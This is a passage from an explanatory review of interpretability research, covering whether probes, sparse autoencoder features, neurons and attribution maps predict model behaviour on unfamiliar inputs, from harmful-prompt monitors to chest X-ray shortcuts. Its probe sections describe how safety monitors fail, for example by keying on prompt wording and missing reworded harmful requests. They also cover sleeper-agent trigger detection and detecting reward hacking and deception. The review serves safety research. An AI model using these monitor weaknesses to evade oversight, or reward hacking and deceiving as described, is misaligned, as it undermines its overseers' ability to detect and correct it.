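Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, show that a prediction of this kind can succeed. They trained 270 small transformers to judge sequences of round brackets. Two rules gave the same answers on the training data. One requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar sequences. The two rules give different answers for the sequence )(, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested.

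The researchers looked at the networks' attention only on familiar sequences. In some networks, an attention head distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, which the nesting rule forbids. These networks were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar sequences. A similar pattern in small language models predicted how they would form English questions from unfamiliar sentences.

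But the attention pattern did not always cause the behaviour it predicted. For one type of head, replacing the pattern with uniform attention improved accuracy under the nesting rule. The pattern indicated which rule the network had learned but interfered with applying it. Uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average but changed accuracy on unfamiliar ones substantially, and the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. A component that seems unimportant in ordinary tests may therefore matter a great deal on outliers.

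Li, Kaufmann and colleagues could discover which patterns were informative because they had hundreds of comparable networks and knew both possible rules. A practitioner usually has one network and no list of possible rules. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to the practitioner's in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a single existing model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer correctly when the input distribution shifted.

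Counterfactual simulation, the most successful method in one study, starts from a known mechanism. In one task, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two limits, and earlier research had located the part of the activations that carries the result of the comparison. The method copies this part from the model's processing of a new prompt into its processing of several familiar prompts. If the outputs change as the mechanism predicts, the model is probably using its usual mechanism on the new prompt, and the method predicts a correct answer.

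This method gave the best predictions in 8 of 10 shifted settings. When prices changed from dollars to lira, its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's confidence. When the names in another task came from a different language, the gap was similar (0.997 compared with 0.77). The advantage was much smaller on a broad exam with a distracting passage added (0.81 compared with 0.77). Questions on that exam share little beyond their multiple-choice format, so researchers know only a small part of the mechanism.

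All these shifts kept the task the same, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work on a semantic outlier, for which the model may have no suitable mechanism. The method also has to run the model on each new input, so it can flag a particular answer as likely to be wrong but can't identify in advance which inputs will cause errors.

Even a successful test supports a claim only about the conditions it covered. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, suggests making those conditions part of the score. For an explanation tested by intervening on a network, the quantity to report is

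average of score(x, a), for x drawn from P and a drawn from Q

where P is a stated distribution of inputs, Q is a stated distribution of interventions, and the score lies within fixed limits. The method adds a confidence interval that remains valid even if the analyst watches the results arrive and decides when to stop. In tests on GPT-2 Small, it showed that the data did not support some apparent differences between methods, and that results depended on the choice of interventions. A narrow interval for one P gives no assurance about another. One-hot attention would have scored well on new bracket structures and still concealed the original network's failures on deeper ones.

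## Testing probes and sparse features on unfamiliar prompts

A probe can serve as a safety monitor for a language model with little extra compute, because the model already computes the activations. A developer might train one on harmful and harmless prompts and use it to flag dangerous requests as they arrive. But users will phrase their requests in ways that don't appear in the developer's dataset. A good score on held-out prompts from that dataset doesn't show that the probe will recognise dangerous requests phrased in new ways.

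To see whether a probe works on unfamiliar prompts, researchers train it on one collection and test it on others that differ in style, topic or source. The results can also show what the probe has learned. A probe for harmful intent should work on every collection, but it will probably fail when the style changes if it has learned the style of its training prompts instead.

A linear probe gives each activation vector h the score

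score(h) = w · h + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe flags a prompt if its score exceeds a threshold. A dense probe uses every number in h. A sparse probe uses only k of the features from a sparse autoencoder. One way to choose them is to calculate, for each feature value zᵢ,

|average of zᵢ over harmful prompts − average of zᵢ over harmless prompts|

and keep the k features with the largest differences. With k = 1, the whole detector is a single feature whose label people can read.

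### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) expected sparse probes to work better than dense ones on unfamiliar prompts. A dense probe has many weights that can pick up minor spurious cues, while a few well-chosen features might capture only the concept.

They tested this on Gemma 2 9B, an openly available language model. The probes had to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. A harmful request still counted as harmful if it included a jailbreak (text meant to overcome a model's refusal) and the model complied.

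The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to some harmful requests. They also turned some harmful texts into harmless tasks, for example by asking the model only to count the words, so that some harmless prompts contained alarming vocabulary.

The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts, and the training set had 4,046. Its harmful requests came from a different collection, AdvBench, and its harmless ones came from ordinary chats and a set of prompts that look toxic but are not. The jailbreaks and the harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capital letters, were also new.

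The dense probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes with a single sparse feature could not fit the training data. Sparse probes with about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

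Part of the problem was that the autoencoder discarded information. When the team trained a dense probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts. On unfamiliar prompts, it fell by 0.048 with the original autoencoder and by 0.039 with the one adapted to chat. An autoencoder can therefore seem to preserve a concept on familiar data while losing information that the probe needs on unfamiliar data.

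The sparse features did help the team find a fault in the data. One of the features that best separated the two training collections responded to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, so a probe could have recognised many harmless prompts by their punctuation. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the main experiment. The sparse features therefore contributed to the dense probe's excellent score, although Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem in other ways.

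### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

After these results, the DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, told the interpretability researcher Sam Marks that the probing experiment was only one reason. Sparse autoencoders had also disappointed on other practical tasks, such as removing knowledge from a model. They missed some concepts and responded unreliably to others, and their few successes seemed narrow or contrived. Nanda argued that if they were a major advance, good uses should not be so hard to find.

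Nanda would have accepted a sparse probe that did slightly worse than a dense one. But the gap was large enough that he suspected the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the autoencoder was not good enough.

Marks objected that the experiment tests a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts. This hypothesis could be false even if an autoencoder divided the activations perfectly into such concepts. Suppose a model recognises harmful intent by combining hundreds of weak signs. A perfect autoencoder would have a feature for each sign, but a probe limited to 20 of those features would miss most of the evidence.

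Smith and colleagues accept this as one possible explanation of their result. But Marks's objection doesn't apply to the probe on rebuilt activations, which could use every direction. Its losses are direct evidence that the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations was incomplete.

Marks also argued that a probe used only as a classifier should not count as an interpretability method. From the dense probe's flag, an operator can tell that a prompt resembles the harmful training examples, but not why. The experiment therefore favours dense probes for detecting harmful prompts, but does not show that they explain anything about the model's response.

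Marks thought a fairer test would have a person read the feature labels and remove the features that reflect a spurious cue. Marks and others had done this with a biography classifier that relied on gender, without needing examples that separated gender from the intended task. Deleting gendered words also worked well, which Marks took as a sign that the task was easier than expected. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would often arise in practice, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting the missing examples.

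### More tasks and harder conditions

Sparse features might be poorly suited to detecting harmful intent in particular. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising whether a headline appeared on the front page. It tested them under ordinary conditions and four difficult ones: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and covariate shift.

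The team tested whether practitioners would benefit from adding sparse probes to their existing methods in ordinary conditions, with scarce data and with unbalanced classes. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and only then measured it on the test data. In ordinary conditions, they chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. Sparse probes didn't improve the average score with scarce data or unbalanced classes either.

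Under covariate shift, validation data from the old distribution cannot show which method will work on the new one. The team therefore compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression, a standard dense probe, on eight shifted test sets. These included translations, prompts with the names of historical figures altered or replaced with cartoon characters, and harder versions of language tasks. The dense probe generally did better.

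A readable feature can mislead, as happened in a test of detecting the phrase "living room". The autoencoder had a feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms. This feature alone reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Lim and colleagues' geometric account concerns directions missing from the dictionary, whereas here the dictionary had a suitable feature that responded to fewer mentions than its label suggested. A practitioner who had checked the label only on English text would have had no reason to doubt it.

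Kantamneni and colleagues also tried something close to the test that Marks proposed, with a language model in place of the person. On three shifted tasks, the language model ranked eight features by how relevant their labels were, and the team removed the least relevant. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight features. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift. Removing irrelevant features cannot repair relevant ones that stopped working, and those apparently caused most of the losses.

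Earlier work had been more favourable to sparse features. In 2024, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported that classifiers built on them could compete with ordinary probes at detecting prompts about biological weapons. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found an advantage for sparse features when a probe uses each feature's highest value in the prompt.

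Kantamneni and colleagues attribute much of this kind of advantage to weak competition. On 60 tasks, sparse probes that used the whole prompt won 19.6% of the time against dense probes that used only its last token (a word or part of a word). The team then gave the dense probes access to the whole prompt too, with the score

score = sum over positions t of aₜ × (v · hₜ)

Here hₜ is the activation vector at position t and v is a learned set of weights. The attention weights aₜ let the probe give more weight to the most informative words. Against this attention probe, the sparse probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

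Dense probes do not always transfer well either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether probes can tell if a question is answerable. They trained the probes on questions about short passages and tested them on four other datasets: similar questions, yes-or-no questions, equations (some with an unknown variable), and questions about the ages of celebrities or unknown people.

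On familiar questions, the dense probe was about 90% accurate and the best sparse features about 80%. On the other datasets, neither kind was consistently better. Both did well on the equations. Some sparse features matched the dense probe on the similar questions and also worked on the celebrities, where the dense probe did badly. However, the sparse features did badly on the yes-or-no questions.

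Good features for the other datasets often existed, but the training questions were not enough to find them. Finding them required labelled examples from the new datasets, which a practitioner does not have for an outlier that has yet to appear. Combining several features improved accuracy on familiar questions but did not beat the best single feature on unfamiliar ones.

### Probes that learned the form of a prompt

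In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found much larger failures with dense probes. They too tried to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using seven language models. They trained each probe on Alpaca's harmless prompts and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested it on three unfamiliar collections. The table gives the percentage of prompts the probes labelled correctly for some of the models.

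| Model | Harmful training prompts | Familiar prompts | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

The probes' accuracy on familiar prompts was above 98% throughout. Wang and colleagues describe drops of 15 to 99 percentage points on new data, but their full results show drops of 4 to 21 points on the harmless collection and 56 to 99 points on the harmful ones. The probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless, and missing harmful prompts is the more dangerous error for a safety monitor. Larger models did not solve the problem.

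To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first replaced them with a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases. Its accuracy on familiar prompts was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. A detector could therefore tell the training collections apart by their wording, without any understanding of harm. The probes could have relied on wording too, but this result doesn't prove that they did.

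The next experiment tested whether the probes detected harm. A language model replaced the dangerous words in harmful prompts with innocent ones while keeping the grammar and length, so a probe that detected harm should have labelled the new prompts harmless. On Gemma 3 4B, the probe trained with Alpaca and AdvBench labelled only 24.4% of the altered AdvBench prompts harmless. Across the models and collections tested, the figure ranged from 8% to 37%, so the probes were apparently responding to the form of the requests.

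When a language model reworded these harmless prompts, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the original phrasing had caused the false alarms. But the probes in the first experiment labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless, so part of the improvement might have occurred because the new wording was unfamiliar. Testing the probes on harmful prompts that remain harmful after rewording would help to separate the two explanations.

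The probes also raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions containing violent-sounding words, such as technical questions about ending a computer program.

When asked to classify the prompts as harmful or harmless, three models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four collections. The probes' failure therefore doesn't show that the models cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But an explicit question may lead a model to compute something that it doesn't normally represent where the probe reads its activations.

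### Why the DeepMind probe held up better

DeepMind's dense probe and the probes trained by Wang and colleagues had similar tasks but very different results on unfamiliar prompts. The DeepMind team removed differences in formatting before training. Their training data also included harmless tasks built around harmful texts, so a probe that relied on alarming words would have made errors during training. Wang and colleagues paired one harmful collection with one harmless collection, each with at most 500 prompts, and their training did not penalise a probe for learning differences in style between the two.

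The shifts also differed. DeepMind trained on HarmBench and tested on AdvBench, which both consist of harmful instructions. Wang and colleagues trained some of their probes with forbidden questions as the harmful examples, then tested them on harmful instructions. Since Alpaca's harmless prompts include many instructions, those probes may have learned to treat an instruction as a sign of harmlessness.

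The two teams also measured success differently. Wang and colleagues kept the threshold fixed, whereas the other team used AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts. Suppose the threshold is 0, and in a new collection all harmless prompts score −5 and all harmful ones −1. The probe flags none of the harmful prompts, so its accuracy on them is 0%, but its AUROC is 100%. A developer with some labelled examples from the new collection could fix the monitor by moving the threshold to −3.

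A shifted threshold cannot explain all of Wang and colleagues' results. On Gemma 3 27B, the probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the harmful HarmBench prompts. Every flagged Dolly prompt therefore scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, so no threshold could separate the two collections perfectly, and the AUROC cannot exceed 89.8%.

The two studies also used different models and different ways of reading the activations. Neither varied all these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. Varied training data is the most plausible main reason, because it directly counters the cues that Wang and colleagues identified.

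### Probes for deception and probes in use

Deception is harder to label than harmful intent, because the same sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake. A probe can also learn to detect the instructions that experimenters use to make a model lie. *Rift* (2026), a study of a small Qwen model, trained probes on true and false answers in one subject, such as geography, and tested them on others, such as science. Every lie followed the same role-play template, while every honest answer followed a short direct question. *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the template. Testing on a new subject can't rule this out, because the template stays the same.

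*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the form of deception as well. Its training data paired honest and deceptive examples that had identical answers, so only the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) determined which was which. Three of five probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on familiar data. Four of the five exceeded 0.95 on one unfamiliar set, but the best reached only 0.706 on another, which involved role-playing.

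The paper suggests that the easier set resembled the training data because in both, only the system prompt separated honest from deceptive examples. In the role-playing set, the answers themselves differed. A probe may therefore do very well on a new dataset because that dataset shares a convenient feature with the training data. Averaging over several unfamiliar sets can hide this, so a practitioner needs to know which kind of deception each set contains.

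The paper also notes that a similar probe by Apollo Research, on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, reached 0.964 on the role-playing data, and suggests that larger models may represent truth more clearly. But using larger models did not fix the harmful-intent probes of Wang and colleagues, so probes on large models still need testing.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) addresses both problems. Its probes receive the question and the reply but not the system prompt, so they cannot rely on an instruction to deceive. It also tests each probe on kinds of lies that were not in its training data.

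Probes can transfer well from very little data when the fault is planted. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) studied models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A probe was built from a single pair of examples, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question about whether it is helpful, with no information about the trigger or the misbehaviour. It separated triggering prompts from others with an AUROC above 99%. As with other planted faults, the training that created the behaviour may have made it unusually easy to detect.

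Probes face further shifts when used in a real product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on monitors for Google's language models, reports that probes struggle with very long inputs and conversations with many turns. Each message in these conversations may look ordinary on its own. A test that changes only the topic of short prompts would miss this weakness.

Demand for such monitors is still growing. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, while a model is running, when it is reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved towards present-day safety work, including monitoring activations. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning,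 so people who read only the text may miss more.

### Neurons as an alternative

Researchers built sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed unreadable. Many neurons responded to several apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. If neurons were readable after all, an analyst could study them directly, without losing the information that an autoencoder loses.

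Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely using neurons as using autoencoder features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) makes the stronger claim that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata argues that many neurons that look hard to interpret started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself".

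Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and its figures preliminary. The figures depend on how weak an activation has to be before the analyst ignores it, and on what counts as one job. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron promotes the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

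Neither the 90% estimate nor the 1% figure comes from a test on unfamiliar inputs. Cammarata's estimate describes what activates the neurons in an audit, and Shone and Dunlap's figure describes what neurons contributed in a sample. A neuron could have one clear function in both and still respond differently to a kind of text that neither included. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier research in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

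In their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. They selected each neuron by what activates it and what it adds to the output, without labelled examples. These detectors generally recognised harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Because they aren't trained on a labelled collection, they can't learn its style, which might be an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. Testing this would require comparing how much performance drops between familiar and unfamiliar collections for neurons and for trained probes, and the results they summarise do not include that comparison.

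The closest thing to a test on unusual inputs is in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, when the alternatives were random text. It could also write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

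Those passages show that a description can remain useful beyond the collection's strongest examples. But their writer was trying to match the description, so they cannot reveal inputs that activate the neuron for a reason the description omits. Random text is also an easy comparison. The "living room" feature would probably have passed both tests in English, where its label was accurate, and still have missed the French phrase.

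Two replies on the forum LessWrong question how widely the Goodfire results apply. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the choice of prompts is crucial because a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate new behaviour in unexpected situations. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, notes that Goodfire's figures for how few neurons matter come from one model, whose loss rose by only 2.9% when the team kept the most active 8% or so of the neurons they were testing. Across 23 models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons to keep the rise in loss within the same limit, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token as the smallest, so an analyst would have far more to read even if each one were clear.

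## Failures found in real data and deployed systems

Experimenters planted most of the faults in the tests described so far, so they knew what a good explanation should show. Real datasets also contain spurious cues that nobody planted. Researchers found the best-known case when attribution maps highlighted the wrong part of a picture.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

Researchers often call this kind of fault a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early 1900s Berlin that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that a commission of experts apparently confirmed the performance. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been responding to subtle cues in the questioner's posture.

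Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe a similar fault in a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. The classifier did about as well on horses as the deep network they compared it with. Its average precision (a summary of precision at every level of recall) was 80.5%, and the network's was 81.6%.

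To see what each model relied on, the team used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes the output back through the model one layer at a time. A unit i receives the relevance

Rᵢ = sum over j of (zᵢⱼ / total contribution to j) × Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer. If unit j has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units, those units get relevances of 4 and 2. The scores of all the pixels therefore add up to the output.

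The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about 20% of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. Nobody had noticed these tags for almost a decade. That classifier no longer recognised the horse when the team removed the tag from a picture, and it labelled a sports car a horse when they added the tag. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the deep network.

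The faulty classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type that summarises local patterns in an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the deep network avoided relying on the tag partly because it was first trained on ImageNet, which is larger and more varied and includes zebras and other similar animals.

The comparison also included an outlier, a shipwreck on land. On ordinary photographs, the Fisher vector model's maps showed that it recognised boats mainly by the water below them. It classified the shipwreck as "airplane", with strong evidence against "boat". For the deep network, the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat". In this case, explanations of familiar pictures correctly suggested how the Fisher vector model would fail on an unfamiliar one, but someone had to think of testing a shipwreck to confirm it.

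### Sorting the maps into groups

Inspecting maps one at a time takes a lot of work. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which works in four steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to similar ones, and look for groups with few links between them.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links, and show the most distinct groups to a person.

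Each well-separated group produces one eigenvalue close to zero, and the next eigenvalue after these is much larger. Eigenvalues of 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.60 would suggest four groups.

For the Fisher vector model, SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs. The maps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones. The team already knew about the tag from single maps, so this confirmed that SpRAy could recover a known fault.

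SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network that the team had missed when inspecting maps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads other images by repeating their border pixels. Airplane photographs mostly have plain sky at the borders, and the network had learned to treat smooth blue padding as a sign of an airplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

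The margins are good evidence that explanations can reveal an unsuspected cue in a deep network trained on real data. But as Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) point out in *DORA*, SpRAy needs a lot of human supervision and may miss cues that vary in shape or position. It also groups only the maps of images in the dataset, so it can't find a cue that the network uses only on other inputs.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

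Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and examined what the networks had learned.

In the first dataset, X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from different sources, as is common practice. The 112,120 without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, and the 408 with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. In the second dataset, both kinds of X-ray came from one region of Spain, which should have reduced such differences.

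Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on the second dataset. Networks trained on the second also did badly on the first. Simpler models had the same problem. The gap remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so a difference in labelling did not explain it.

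The external test revealed the failure without an explanation method, and the explanations helped identify its causes. DeGrave and colleagues used a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. Its maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows and other annotations, the image edges and the outline of the heart.

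They also trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to make X-rays without COVID-19 resemble those with it, and vice versa. In a GAN, one network alters images and another is trained to distinguish the results from real ones. The GAN changed the density of the lungs, which is medically sensible, but it also added or removed side markers and changed the image borders. An attribution map shows what one network used on one image, whereas the GAN can learn any difference between the two groups of images, whether or not a classifier uses it. The team therefore ran their classifiers on the altered images, and the predictions reliably changed.

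Finally, DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays by hand. They swapped the side markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The predicted log odds of the disease rose by 13.85 for the healthy patient, which multiplied the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the infected patient, which divided them by about 280. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect than the marker on the healthy patient's X-ray, and none did on the infected patient's. Moving the shoulders in an X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to appear in images of infected patients, multiplied the odds by about 700.

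These edits matter because a map can highlight a marker that has little influence on the output, as happened in the experiments with planted cues. Here the map was used to choose which marker to edit, and the edit showed that the network depended on it.

A good score on external data would not have ruled out shortcuts either. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If more men than women have the disease in both datasets, a network can gain accuracy in both by recognising men. The networks also relied on the patient's position, a cue that carried over between the datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease, since half disappeared on external data and shortcuts probably accounted for part of the rest.

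The harm to patients was probably small. According to Imaging Technology News, several hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests.

Later work looked for such shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "detectives", networks that are each built to detect one kind of shortcut. If a detective can separate infected patients from healthy ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This approach can prevent a fault that an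 explanation would reveal only after training, but it misses any shortcut that no detective was built to detect.

### Attribution maps compared with radiologists

A radiologist may want to use an attribution map to check a single diagnosis. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested whether these maps mark the right place. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs, on X-rays from a large public dataset. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. The team compared the second group's outlines, and those from seven attribution methods, with the outlines from the first two radiologists.

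One measure was the overlap between two outlined areas:

overlap = area in both outlines / area in at least one outline

If a map marks 100 pixels and the radiologists mark 80, with 45 in common, the overlap is 45 out of the 135 pixels marked by either, or one third. For the other measure, the hit rate, only the map's brightest point has to fall inside the radiologists' outline.

Grad-CAM did best among the seven methods, but its overlap was on average about a quarter lower than the human benchmark's, and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did better than the benchmark radiologists at outlining two of the findings, but much worse on small, scattered or irregular ones. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76% lower.

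The model detected medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, accurately (AUROC 0.969), but the brightest point of its heat map fell on the device only 36% of the time. Low resolution may be part of the reason. According to The Decoder's *Clinical AI*, the software stretches a heat map of only 14 × 14 cells over an image of about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels. Each cell therefore covers roughly 143 × 143 pixels, which is too coarse to trace a thin tube.

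A map can miss the finding because the method failed to show what the model used, or because the model used something other than the finding. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that these causes are difficult to tell apart. In the second case, the map would correctly show that the model relied on a shortcut, but it would count as an error on the benchmark, which measures agreement with radiologists.

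These figures come only from X-rays on which the model had correctly detected a finding, so they do not show how the maps behave when the model is wrong. Grad-CAM's maps were more accurate when the model was more confident, so they are likely to be worse on uncertain cases, where a doctor is most likely to want a second opinion.

### Shortcuts in newer models

Shortcuts remain a problem in medical AI. A review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable X-ray models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason. It also notes that adding data does not necessarily help. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, cites an experiment that detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of recordings, as well as COVID-19 classifiers that did just as well when researchers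 covered the lungs.

Neither test needed an attribution method. Each removed the evidence a doctor would use and checked whether the task was still possible. The result on silent segments proves that the recordings contain a shortcut, but not that a classifier trained on the full recordings depends on it.

*Chimera* (2025) applies the same idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It tests whether these models rely on the wording of a question and its answer options by removing the picture and checking whether they still do better than a baseline. The study puts this shortcut at about 15% in openly available models, with larger models somewhat less prone to it. The task was to recognise what a diagram or picture shows, chosen because general knowledge helps little with it, so the result points to clues in the wording. It does not show how often larger models use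 such clues when the picture is included.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) observes that explanation-based audits have repeatedly uncovered hidden failures in accurate models. The cases above support this, but they cannot show how often such audits succeed, because a team that inspects a thousand maps and finds no hidden cue, such as a copyright tag, usually has no result to publish.

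In each case, the fault was also visible in existing data. The benchmark contained the tags, and the X-rays contained the side markers, so the researchers could examine images that triggered the fault before they knew what it was. A cue that first appears after deployment would not be in that data.

### Grouping errors in latent space

A more systematic approach starts from the model's errors. A developer with labelled validation examples can list them, but can't tell from a list of 2,000 errors what they have in common. To find what they share, error-grouping methods group the errors in the latent space of another network, usually one trained to place pictures close to matching captions.

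*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) converts each validation example into a vector in this space and fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups. For an example with the vector z, the correct label y and the model's prediction ŷ, the fit maximises the sum over examples of

log [sum over groups s of P(s) × P(z | s) × P(y | s)^γ × P(ŷ | s)^γ]

The term P(z | s) favours groups of similar pictures. The other two terms favour groups with consistent labels and predictions, such as photographs of cats that the model calls dogs. A larger γ gives more weight to these errors and less to visual similarity. *Domino* then looks for the caption that best matches the group's average picture relative to the class average, such as "a photo of a cat in the snow".

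*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) trains a linear probe for each class on the pictures' vectors to separate the examples the model gets right from those it gets wrong. The probe's weights give a direction that runs from typical errors to typical successes. Pictures at either end show what makes the class hard or easy, and captions that align with the direction describe it in words. A single direction is a simple summary, but it can blend unrelated causes of failure. If a model fails on both cats in snow and cats behind glass, a single direction would have to average the two, while *Domino* could put them in separate groups.

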